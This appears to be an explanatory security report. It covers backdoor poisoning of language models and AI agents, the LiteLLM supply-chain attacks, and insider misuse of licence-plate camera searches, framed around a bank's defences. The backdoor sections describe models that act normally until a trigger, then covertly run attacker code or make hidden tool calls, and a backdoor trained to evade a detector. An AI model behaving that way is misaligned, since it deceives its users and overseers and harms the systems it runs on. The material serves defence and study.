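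The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so more than 20 times as much clean data gave no protection. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model so that a trigger would make it answer harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

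Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as they continued training the model on clean data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and also put the models through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled.

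The attack poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. When the trigger could occur naturally in the victim's own file names, the attack worked on 92.7% of requests to the largest model and 13.1% of requests to the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent read, the attack worked on 10.5% and 2.1% of requests, respectively.

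The well-known figure of 250 documents does not apply to this attack. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 of Hu and colleagues' documents. When they used 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Still, the attack's success rate rose with model size, which is worrying because the largest commercial models are far larger than any in either study.

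Filtering the training data is difficult because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to do harm. The more effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments also looked like ordinary prose, so a filter could not detect it by looking for an unusual format. The Australian Cyber Security Centre nevertheless considers prevention more effective than detection for many data risks. It advises organisations to choose reputable sources and to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it.

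Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferred answers switched off a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning, but Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors survived ordinary safety training. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model might therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it, but would have no good reason to assume it had.

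### Why clean tests do not prove a model clean

A backdoored model behaves normally until it receives the trigger, so ordinary tests measure only its normal behaviour. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for the same model without poisoning. In a test of computer commands, the poisoned agents never issued the harmful command in response to ordinary requests.

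Testers have no realistic chance of finding the trigger by guessing. Models divide text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 pieces. With a vocabulary that size, a trigger five pieces long could be any of roughly 300,000 billion billion combinations. A large test can miss even a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, 10,000 test requests have only a 1% chance of including it.

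If the bank's 10,000 clean results come from a random sample of real requests, the true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.03%. With a million requests a month, that still allows up to 300 bad responses. An attacker who knows the trigger can also send it whenever they like, and the sample would then no longer represent the requests the model receives.

Testers who read only an agent's answers can miss a backdoor even when they trigger it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents with backdoors that make a hidden tool call while giving the user the same answer as usual. The bank's tests therefore need to compare the tool calls as well, using logs recorded by the surrounding software rather than generated by the model.

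### Scanning for backdoors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in three main steps:

1. It gives the model the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, with no message after them, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A poisoned model often recites parts of its poisoned examples.
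2. It looks for fragments of text that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary requests and scores the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual, and the model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the request.

The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time.

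*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner did less well on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output varies. It found a working trigger in most but not all of these.

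Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about one time in 18. The false alarm rate matters to anyone who scans a large public collection. Suppose 10,000 models include ten with backdoors, and the scanner catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would find about nine backdoored models and flag about 100 clean ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

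A clean scan would still be useful in this example, because it would reduce the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. But the calculation assumes that real attackers use backdoors like the ones in the test. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds, and recommends using it as one part of a layered defence. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the bank could scan its email screener but not the hosted model behind its assistant.

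Other methods give investigators a lead without finding a working trigger. When the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was tested on one backdoored model, the top-ranked results were phrases about deployment that were close to the real trigger but did not set off the backdoor. An investigator would have known where to look, but an automatic check that flagged only bad behaviour would have passed the model.

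*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted original it was made from, and looks for text to which the changes respond unusually strongly. It also needs several clean variants of the original to show which changes are normal. In the main test, it correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A refined version of the detector raised no false alarms on six clean models, while a simpler version flagged two.

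The detector no longer worked when the attacker knew about it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for anything that raised the detector's score, and the detector failed on all eight. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on normal requests. The defences against prompt injection that Nasr and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Khilar's models were also small, and the task was artificial. In other research that Khilar cites, a detector for poisoned adapters was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing on models with 7 billion.

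Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who builds the weights of certain kinds of neural network directly can hide a backdoor that no practical inspection will detect. Khilar describes proofs of this by Goldwasser and others, but the proofs do not cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples. One researcher argues that defenders can always recover these learned backdoors, because any trigger a model can learn from examples is simple enough to reconstruct.

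If that is right, a dishonest publisher is a greater danger than a poisoned web page, and no scan can replace knowing who made the model. Detecting when a backdoor becomes active can still help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly in experimental models, even when the researchers had not shown the probes the trigger.

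The bank can also choose where to use a model it cannot fully check. If the email screener has a backdoor, an attacker might get one planted instruction past it, but the screener cannot issue a refund or send out a record. The same model could do far more damage if it controlled the refund tool. Hu and colleagues recommend controls on agents' actions, such as checking commands before they run, because these work whatever the trigger is.

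## What do attacks on AI suppliers show about layered safeguards?

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, in March 2026 and again in October. The company behind it rebuilt its release process between the two attacks, so the October attacker faced several safeguards meant to prevent a repeat. LiteLLM later published an account of how each safeguard failed.

Williams (2026) notes in *AI Autopsy* that LiteLLM can hold keys to models from many companies, which makes it a valuable target. The security company Wiz reports in *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) that 36% of the cloud environments in its data contained LiteLLM.

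### March: in through a security scanner

A criminal group called TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that checks software for known flaws. According to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise*, on 19 March the group used a stolen token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, a site where programmers store code and run automated builds. Many companies ran the scanner in their release process, and the malicious version could copy any credentials it found there.

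LiteLLM's automated pipeline for testing and publishing its software ran the Trivy scanner without pinning it to an exact version. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the scanner copied the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On 24 March, TeamPCP used the token to upload malicious releases, which PyPI blocked about 45 minutes later.

Two ordinary precautions could have prevented the theft. LiteLLM could have pinned the scanner by its hash. Pinning it by version label would probably have failed, because the attackers had changed almost all the labels. LiteLLM could also have run the scanner without access to the publishing token, which it did not need to look for flaws.

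The attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM without having to change its source code. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* notes that these versions had no matching release on GitHub, so anyone who checked there could have spotted them. Customers who ran the official container image were not affected because the image pinned the versions of the packages it used, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

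The discovery was partly luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* describes a bug that made the malware start endless copies of itself and crash the computer. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Analysts disagree about whether TeamPCP specifically targeted AI companies. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and that LiteLLM was caught up in it. HackerNoon argues that the group's choice of a program with access to so many keys was no coincidence. Both could be right if the group stole tokens indiscriminately and then used the most valuable ones first.

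The stolen credentials probably led to further attacks. Three days later, TeamPCP published malicious versions of a package from Telnyx, a communications company. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who thought the Telnyx token most likely came from the LiteLLM theft. He inferred this partly from the timing.

Estimates of the damage in March vary because they measure different things. TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* repeated an early claim of up to 500,000 downloads. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, and that another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*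 (Ofonagoro, 2026) also mentions hundreds of thousands of build pipelines, but one company can run hundreds of pipelines. All these figures measure exposure, not how many organisations the thieves went on to break into.

### What LiteLLM changed

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a private repository (a store for a project's files and their history) and began signing its container images, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. LiteLLM also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named build process and gives it a short-lived credential each time. LiteLLM therefore no longer has a permanent publishing token that a thief could copy.

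These changes closed the route that TeamPCP had used. They also made control of LiteLLM's GitHub account more valuable to an attacker, because the official build process could now publish without a stored token.

In May, attackers ran their own code inside the official release process of TanStack, a family of web-programming packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). They used a short-lived credential they obtained there to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. These versions carried valid provenance at SLSA build level 3 because the official process had built them.

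### October: one forgotten key

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account of the October attack and corrects the company's earlier updates. On 27 May LiteLLM accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system for running AI agents that propose changes to code. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

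The Agent Platform only needed permission to propose changes, but it held a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with all of the owner's permissions. After the attacker copied the token, GitHub did not require a second proof of identity, even for sensitive changes, because the owner had already supplied one before GitHub issued the token.

The attacker then ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers who helped maintain the software. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before* (Zanki, 2026) found that such jobs ran 11 days before the malicious release, which fits LiteLLM's date of 10 October.

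Next, the attacker tried to make the release process fetch its code from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. Branch protection, a GitHub rule that blocks changes until authorised people approve them, stopped this attempt. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change.

Normally, an authorised engineer started a release and the account tied to the office laptop approved it. But LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get repairs out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's own release system then built, signed and published the malicious code as version 1.107.0.

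### Seven safeguards and one token

| Safeguard | What it was meant to stop | What happened | What would have kept it independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking leaked keys | Use of a key after it leaks | Staff missed the master key | A second person or program that checks that the old key no longer works |
| Least privilege | Wider damage from a stolen token | The agent platform held an owner's token | A separate account that can only propose changes |
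| Second proof of identity | Use of a stolen login | The token bypassed it | A physical security key for every change to the security rules |
| Branch protection | Unapproved changes to the release process | It held, then the attacker switched it off | A rule that no single owner can change |
| Two-person release approval | Publication by one thief | The thief had several people's tokens | Approval on a separate device, enforced outside GitHub |
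| Signing and provenance | Files from the wrong source | The official process signed the malicious files | A check by a separate system that the source is the real repository |
| Logs | Concealment of an attack | The attacker deleted the release records | Immediate copies in storage that GitHub accounts cannot alter |

Each remedy in the last column addresses the way that safeguard failed. Most would prevent someone holding the owner's token from controlling a decision. GitHub held the code, the approval rules and the build records, so an attacker who controlled an owner's account could defeat several layers at once.

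Two-person approval had the same weakness even before LiteLLM relaxed it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to loosen or remove the rule. LiteLLM believes the attacker used separate accounts instead because changing the rule would have left more conspicuous traces in the logs. The stricter rule might therefore have helped staff notice the attack, though it could not have stopped a determined attacker with the owner's token. But the attacker had already switched off branch protection, which was also conspicuous, and still published the release.

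Help Net Security reports that the build record for the container image listed the lookalike repository as its source. Because the record was accurate, a program that compared the listed name with the real repository's name before publication could have blocked the release. That program would have to run somewhere the owner's token could not change it.

Independent safeguards can also slow an emergency response. Security firms spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after publication. The release was off PyPI by 13:23. The container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the container registry. A supplier can avoid some of this delay by giving more people permission to withdraw a release than to publish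 one, since a mistaken withdrawal does much less harm.

### What happened to LiteLLM's users

The October release was available on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* traces the figure to ClickPy, a source of download data. Downloads can outnumber victims because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times.

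The figure is much lower than LiteLLM's usual number of downloads. The security company Socket puts the usual number at about 23 million a week, or roughly 240,000 in the time the malicious release was available. If traffic was normal during that time, only about a fifth of downloads were of the malicious version. Pinning to older versions probably explains much of the difference.

Anyone who installed the release was at risk even if they never used LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (2026) that the malware used Python's startup process, so it ran whenever any Python program started in the affected environment. Removing the package did not make stolen keys safe again, and LiteLLM told users to replace every credential the computer could access.

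Customers had little time to respond. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin counts that time from the upload of the release, and Help Net Security counts it from the theft of the data. On Martin's count, a customer who heard about the attack when PyPI removed the release had less than three hours to change its keys before the testing began. After the March attack, according to Williams, Wiz saw thieves start testing stolen credentials in as little as 24 hours.

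No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since companies may not have detected a breach or may have chosen not to announce it.

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that by early November 2026, Wiz had counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had reported security incidents since the start of October. The attackers often looked for customers' keys to AI models. Wiz found no shared flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all the incidents.

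Wiz followed the stolen keys of two customers. Somebody tested each key within half an hour of its theft. One key was then used for between 14 and 120 requests a day, until a burst of about 800,000 requests over 30 hours that started on the fourth day. The other was used for about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, a week after the theft. Together, the requests would have cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

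A spending limit would have contained that cost even if nobody had detected the theft. If the bank's gateway key stopped working after £500 of use in a day, a thief could run up at most £500 a day. The bank could also look for small numbers of requests from unfamiliar addresses, which might reveal a stolen key days before anyone used it heavily. But a spending limit would not protect customers' records if the same key gave access to them.

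### Similar attacks on other suppliers

Tensorlake sells sandboxes in which AI agents can run code. On 7 October 2026, someone added malicious files to the source code of its programming kit under a maintainer's name, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). The project's own release process published them a day later. LiteLLM's official process also published a malicious release, but at Tensorlake the attacker had put the harmful files in the official source, so a check on the source repository's name would have passed.

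*Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that researchers detected the malicious kit about 11 minutes after it was published. At the kit's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded about 13 times by then. The malware ran when programmers installed the kit on their own computers, where it could reach their passwords and tokens. Tensorlake's sandbox technology did not fail, because the malware ran outside it.

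The Tensorlake malware also made it risky to follow the usual advice to revoke stolen credentials immediately, because it could monitor a stolen GitHub token and run destructive code if the victim revoked it. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to remove the malware's persistent components before revoking the token. A sensible order is to disconnect the computer, remove the monitoring code and then revoke the token from a clean machine. LiteLLM had no such reason to delay in May, because it had leaked its master key by mistake and no malware was monitoring the key.

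The theft of GitHub tokens with broad permissions was a known problem before the LiteLLM attack. In August 2025 attackers published eight malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools, which stayed available for five hours and 20 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports that the malware used AI coding assistants on victims' computers to search for sensitive files. In a second wave, attackers used stolen credentials to make private repositories public. They particularly targeted the kind of GitHub token that later gave the LiteLLM attacker an owner's powers.

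The Nx attack also shows a limit of egress control. The malware put the stolen data in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. A company that blocked unfamiliar websites but let its programmers use GitHub could have missed this. The TanStack attackers sent data through a privacy-focused messaging service that companies were unlikely to block. A strict list of permitted destinations would block the messaging service, but programmers cannot do much work without GitHub, so limiting what each token can do there matters more than controlling access to the site.

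### What incident reports leave out

Published cases are a poor guide to how often layered safeguards work, because attacks that the safeguards stop rarely become news. Suppose one supplier's safeguards stop 99 attacks out of 100, and another's fail against the only attack they face. Each supplier would have one published incident, so counting incidents would make them look equally secure.

Even within a single case, we may learn that a layer worked only because the attack later succeeded. LiteLLM disclosed that branch protection had once blocked the attacker as part of its investigation into how the attacker eventually got through. If the attacker had given up after being blocked, the company might never have published anything.

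Early explanations of an attack can also lead companies to fix the wrong problem. On 22 October, Help Net Security reported that LiteLLM believed the attacker had taken tokens from the logs of an internal gateway, possibly through a recently patched software flaw. The next day, LiteLLM traced the attack to the unrevoked master key. A company that acted only on the first explanation might have cleaned up its logs and installed the patch but left its own leaked keys active.

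Suppliers wrote many of these accounts of their own failures, and much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Zanki's finding is useful because it supports LiteLLM's timeline from outside the company. But outsiders cannot check everything, particularly after an attacker has deleted records.

One attack is enough to prove that a particular failure is possible, such as a single token defeating both branch protection and release approval. But it cannot show how likely that failure is elsewhere, or whether one more safeguard would have stopped the attacker, who might have found another route.

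OpenNET's *В ходе атаки GhostAction скомпрометировано 817 репозиториев на GitHub* describes how, in September 2025, attackers stole the PyPI token of FastUUID, a package LiteLLM depends on. Researchers noticed unusual activity and raised the alarm before anyone published a malicious version, which protected FastUUID's users. By then the campaign had stolen 3,325 secrets, and the researchers went on to find similar malicious code in 816 other repositories.

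## What stops employees from misusing an AI system they are allowed to use?

Unlike the attackers who compromised LiteLLM, who needed stolen tokens, an employee who misuses an AI system already has a valid login, so most controls against outsiders do little. An identity check only confirms who the employee is. A classifier will not flag a question about a customer's account, because staff ask such questions all day. When such a question is improper, it is only because of the employee's reason for asking, which the employee can keep private.

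Suppose the bank gives its 10,000 staff their own version of the assistant, which searches customers' records and internal documents. An ordinary user might look up a neighbour's balance. An administrator could also switch off an alarm beforehand or delete the log entry afterwards, so a control that works against ordinary users may not work against administrators.

### Police officers and licence-plate cameras

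Some of the best-documented misuse involves automated licence-plate readers, cameras that use AI to record passing cars. Flock Safety, the most prominent American supplier, has installed more than 120,000 of them, and police can search its database to see where a car has been. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) describes a Washington Post investigation into officers who used such systems to spy on people, including girlfriends and ex-wives. The Post counted at least 50 officers who had been accused, charged or convicted.

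In several cases, the person being tracked raised the alarm. According to the criminal complaint described in Madison365's *Milwaukee police officer charged with using Flock cameras*, a Milwaukee resident checked his number plate on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that compiles public search logs, and found that someone had searched for it. Prosecutors accuse an officer of making 179 searches to track someone he was dating and that person's ex-partner. FOX6 Milwaukee's *Milwaukee police officer resigns, Flock search misconduct case* (2026) reports that the officer pleaded not guilty. In Katy, Texas, an officer's ex-wife complained that he somehow knew where she was, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information*. Investigators then found that he had searched for her car.

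The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, came under investigation after his ex-girlfriend sought a restraining order. A judge refused the order but suggested that she complain to the sheriff, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A Georgia police chief allegedly tracked his ex-girlfriend's license plate 600 times*, which retells the Post's reporting. The sheriff's office called in state investigators, who arrested the chief in November 2025, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Braselton Police Chief for Harassment and Stalking* (2025). He died before trial, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

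Internal checks exposed other cases. In Mooresville, North Carolina, an audit found that an officer had made 31 searches for personal purposes, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026). KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* cites court records from Shively, Kentucky, that allege an officer made 2,048 searches between January and May, including 241 while his ex-girlfriend had a protection order against him. Flock's automated audit tool flagged the searches, apparently months later, and police arrested him the next day.

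The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) found that internal investigations had first uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases it reviewed. Most emerged after victims went to the police. The institute relied on press reports, and it represents residents who are suing two cities over license plate cameras. Many departments began regular audits only in 2026, so internal checks may now find a larger share.

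### Giving the assistant its user's permissions

A company can connect an assistant to its records through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If that account can read everything, the assistant has to decide what each user may know, and a user may be able to persuade it to reveal more than it should. The records system can't restrict access by employee because every request comes from the same account, and its logs may not show which employee asked.

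An assistant is safer when it presents a token tied to the person asking. If an employee cannot open a file, the assistant cannot open it for them, however persuasive the request. This also limits the confused deputy problem, because the assistant has no permissions beyond the user's own.

Even so, the assistant can expose files whose permissions were always too wide. Suppose someone saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder that all staff can open. Few people knew about it, and finding it meant browsing thousands of folders. Now any employee can ask what their manager earns, and the assistant will find the spreadsheet and quote the figure. The bank should review permissions before it switches the assistant on, starting with files that everyone can open. It can leave unreviewed folders out of the search.

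Access to licence-plate data was often just as wide. Police in Savannah, Georgia, shared theirs with more than 1,700 agencies, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. State investigators charged an officer from Polk County, Georgia, with misusing another department's system, which she could access because she served on a drug task force, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Former Polk County Police Officer* (2026). Katy now lets only officers with an investigative role search the database.

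### Asking for a reason

Flock long required officers to type a reason for each search but accepted almost anything. IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found the entry "TBD" in more than 6,300 searches by over 30 agencies. In Norfolk, Virginia, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026).

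Flock later replaced the text box with a list of offences. The EFF objects that this makes improper searches easier to hide, because officers do not have to prove that the offence they choose is the real reason. The Kentucky and North Carolina cases show how officers can give false reasons. The Shively officer allegedly claimed to be investigating drugs, and the Mooresville officer listed most of her searches as motor vehicle infractions, according to ABC7's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*. In California, Flock also blocks searches containing certain words about immigration or reproductive healthcare, according to a Flock Safety notice. A user can get past that filter by giving a different reason.

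A stated reason is more useful if software can check it. By the end of 2026, Flock will require a case number for every search. Officers will be able to skip this in an emergency, but WSB-TV reports that an administrator will then review what they did. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated case, so the software should also check that the officer is assigned to the case and that the car appears in it.

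A bank could let an employee open a customer's record only while handling an enquiry from that customer. An employee could invent an enquiry, but that would leave a false entry for an auditor to find.

### Making access expire

Police in Costa Mesa, California, placed an officer on leave in December 2023. Six months later he used the department's licence-plate system to find the address of his mistress's new boyfriend, according to New Santa Ana (2026). He later pleaded guilty to several charges. The Institute for Justice also lists an officer in Akron, Ohio, who could still run searches while on leave and again while suspended.

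Such gaps appear when a person has to remember to remove access, as with the master key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke. Time-limited access ends after a set period, perhaps 90 days, unless a manager renews it, so nobody has to remember to remove it. When employees leave or are suspended, 90 days is far too long to wait, so the personnel system should cancel their logins and tokens immediately.

Someone whose login has been cancelled can still borrow a colleague's. Savannah's police dismissed an officer after an audit found 983 searches on her account. Investigators concluded that she had given her login to her husband, an immigration agent whose agency had no access to Savannah's data. A physical security key makes sharing a login harder, though a willing colleague can still run the search for someone else.

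### Who checks the administrators?

In some towns, the police chief is also the administrator of the Flock system, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over its misuse. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* reports that Flock plans to suspend an account automatically while someone reviews suspicious activity. If the local administrator does the review, a chief who holds that role could clear his own account.

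Separation of duties is meant to prevent such misuse. At a bank, one team could run the assistant, another grant access to records and a third read the logs. Someone outside the administrators' team would have to approve changes to the alarms. Two dishonest people could still work together, but each would have to trust the other.

The bank should send log entries immediately to storage that its administrators do not control and that accepts additions but not changes. It can also link the entries in a hash chain:

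hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The hash function H calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so altering entry 500 changes every later hash. An auditor who has kept an outside copy of the latest hash can detect the alteration. Without that copy, an administrator could recalculate the whole chain undetected. Auditors also cannot use the chain to find events that the system never logged, so they need an alarm that sounds when entries stop arriving.

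Katy's police describe Flock's audit trail as permanent and unalterable, and they used it as evidence against their own officer. But somebody has to examine the logs, and according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety introduces Audit Assistance tool for accountable public safety technology*, checks were usually manual and reactive, even though Flock had always recorded every search. Publishing the logs lets outsiders help check them, as happened in Milwaukee, but suspects could also learn from them that the police are looking for their cars.

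### Random audits and sanctions

Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, made more than 15,000 Flock searches in 2025. The acting chief said it would be "unreasonable" to go through years of old searches line by line, according to La Nación's *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches* (2026). An EFF investigator replied that the chief was admitting he could not ensure every search was legitimate.

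Random audits are a compromise. If auditors check a fraction r of all searches, and an employee makes n improper ones, the chance that the auditors check at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Auditing a 1% sample of searches in Fall River would mean checking about 150 a year. An officer who made 31 improper searches, as in Mooresville, would have a 27% chance of having at least one checked. With 179 searches, the number alleged in Milwaukee, the chance would be 83%. Someone who looked up a neighbour once would have a 1% chance. Auditors can also accept a plausible but false reason for a search. If they recognise only half of the improper searches they check, the chance of catching the officer who made 31 falls from 27% to 14%.

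The bank could therefore check a larger share of the searches where a single look can do serious harm, such as those involving a colleague or a well-known customer. Katy's police audit a random sample of officers every month and everyone with search access every quarter.

Sanctions can deter misuse if staff expect to be caught, but the penalties for misusing licence plate readers vary widely. A former lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, received 18 months' probation for unlawful use of computers after tracking his estranged wife, according to KCUR's *Kansas lawsuit challenges Wichita Police license plate cameras as unconstitutional* (2026). A lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, was suspended for two days after monitoring several people, according to the Institute for Justice.

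The law may also fail to cover some misuse. In Stow, Massachusetts, the charges against an officer accused of tracking his ex-girlfriend cover his use of state databases but not his use of Flock, according to Jalopnik's *Woman Changed Her Identity To Escape Abusive Cop Ex-Boyfriend*. The bank's rules should therefore state which uses are forbidden and what the penalties are.

### When most alarms are false

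A detector can check every employee by looking for unusual behaviour. But misuse may be so rare that most of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose five of the bank's 10,000 staff are misusing the assistant, and a detector catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest staff. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
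| Honest staff | 100 | 9,895 | 9,995 |

Only about one in 23 of the flagged employees is a misuser, so an alarm justifies a discreet check but not an accusation. Someone outside the employee's team could compare the flagged searches with the employee's work, and open an investigation only if the two do not match. Automatic suspension would lock out about 100 honest people to stop four or five misusers. Locking them out might be acceptable if a review takes an hour, but not if it takes a month.

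Some honest employees are also more likely to be flagged than others. Flock's tool looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, so night-shift workers and investigators on long cases could be flagged for doing their jobs. The bank should compare employees with others who do similar work, and check whether false alarms are concentrated in particular jobs or shifts.

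A second detector as good as the first would narrow the flagged group to about four misusers and one honest employee if the two made independent errors. Their errors would probably overlap, though, because the same unusual job could trigger both.

In McDonough, Georgia, the police department decided that all 32 searches Flock's tool flagged between January and July 2026 were legitimate, according to WSB-TV (2026). These may all have been false alarms, but the department was judging its own officers and did not explain why the tool had flagged the searches, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. In Albany, Georgia, by contrast, five officers lost their jobs and were arrested after an internal audit, according to a Flock press release (2026).

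An audit of Atlanta police officers' Flock searches flagged about 79 of 115,578 for further review, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026). The investigation was still under way in November, when 95.5 WSB published *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). These figures don't measure how much misuse the checks missed. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* points out that nobody has independently evaluated Flock's tool.

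### Detectors trained on invented employees

Researchers rarely obtain a real company's staff records, let alone records that identify every misuser, so many test insider detectors on synthetic data. One widely used dataset, from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, simulates logins, emails, web visits and file copying at an imaginary organisation where some employees misuse their access.

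In one version of the simulated collection, 70 of the 1,000 employees are misusers. The detector from the bank example would correctly flag 63 of them and wrongly flag about nine honest employees, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be right, compared with fewer than one in 20 at the bank. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but misusers are 140 times as common in the simulation.

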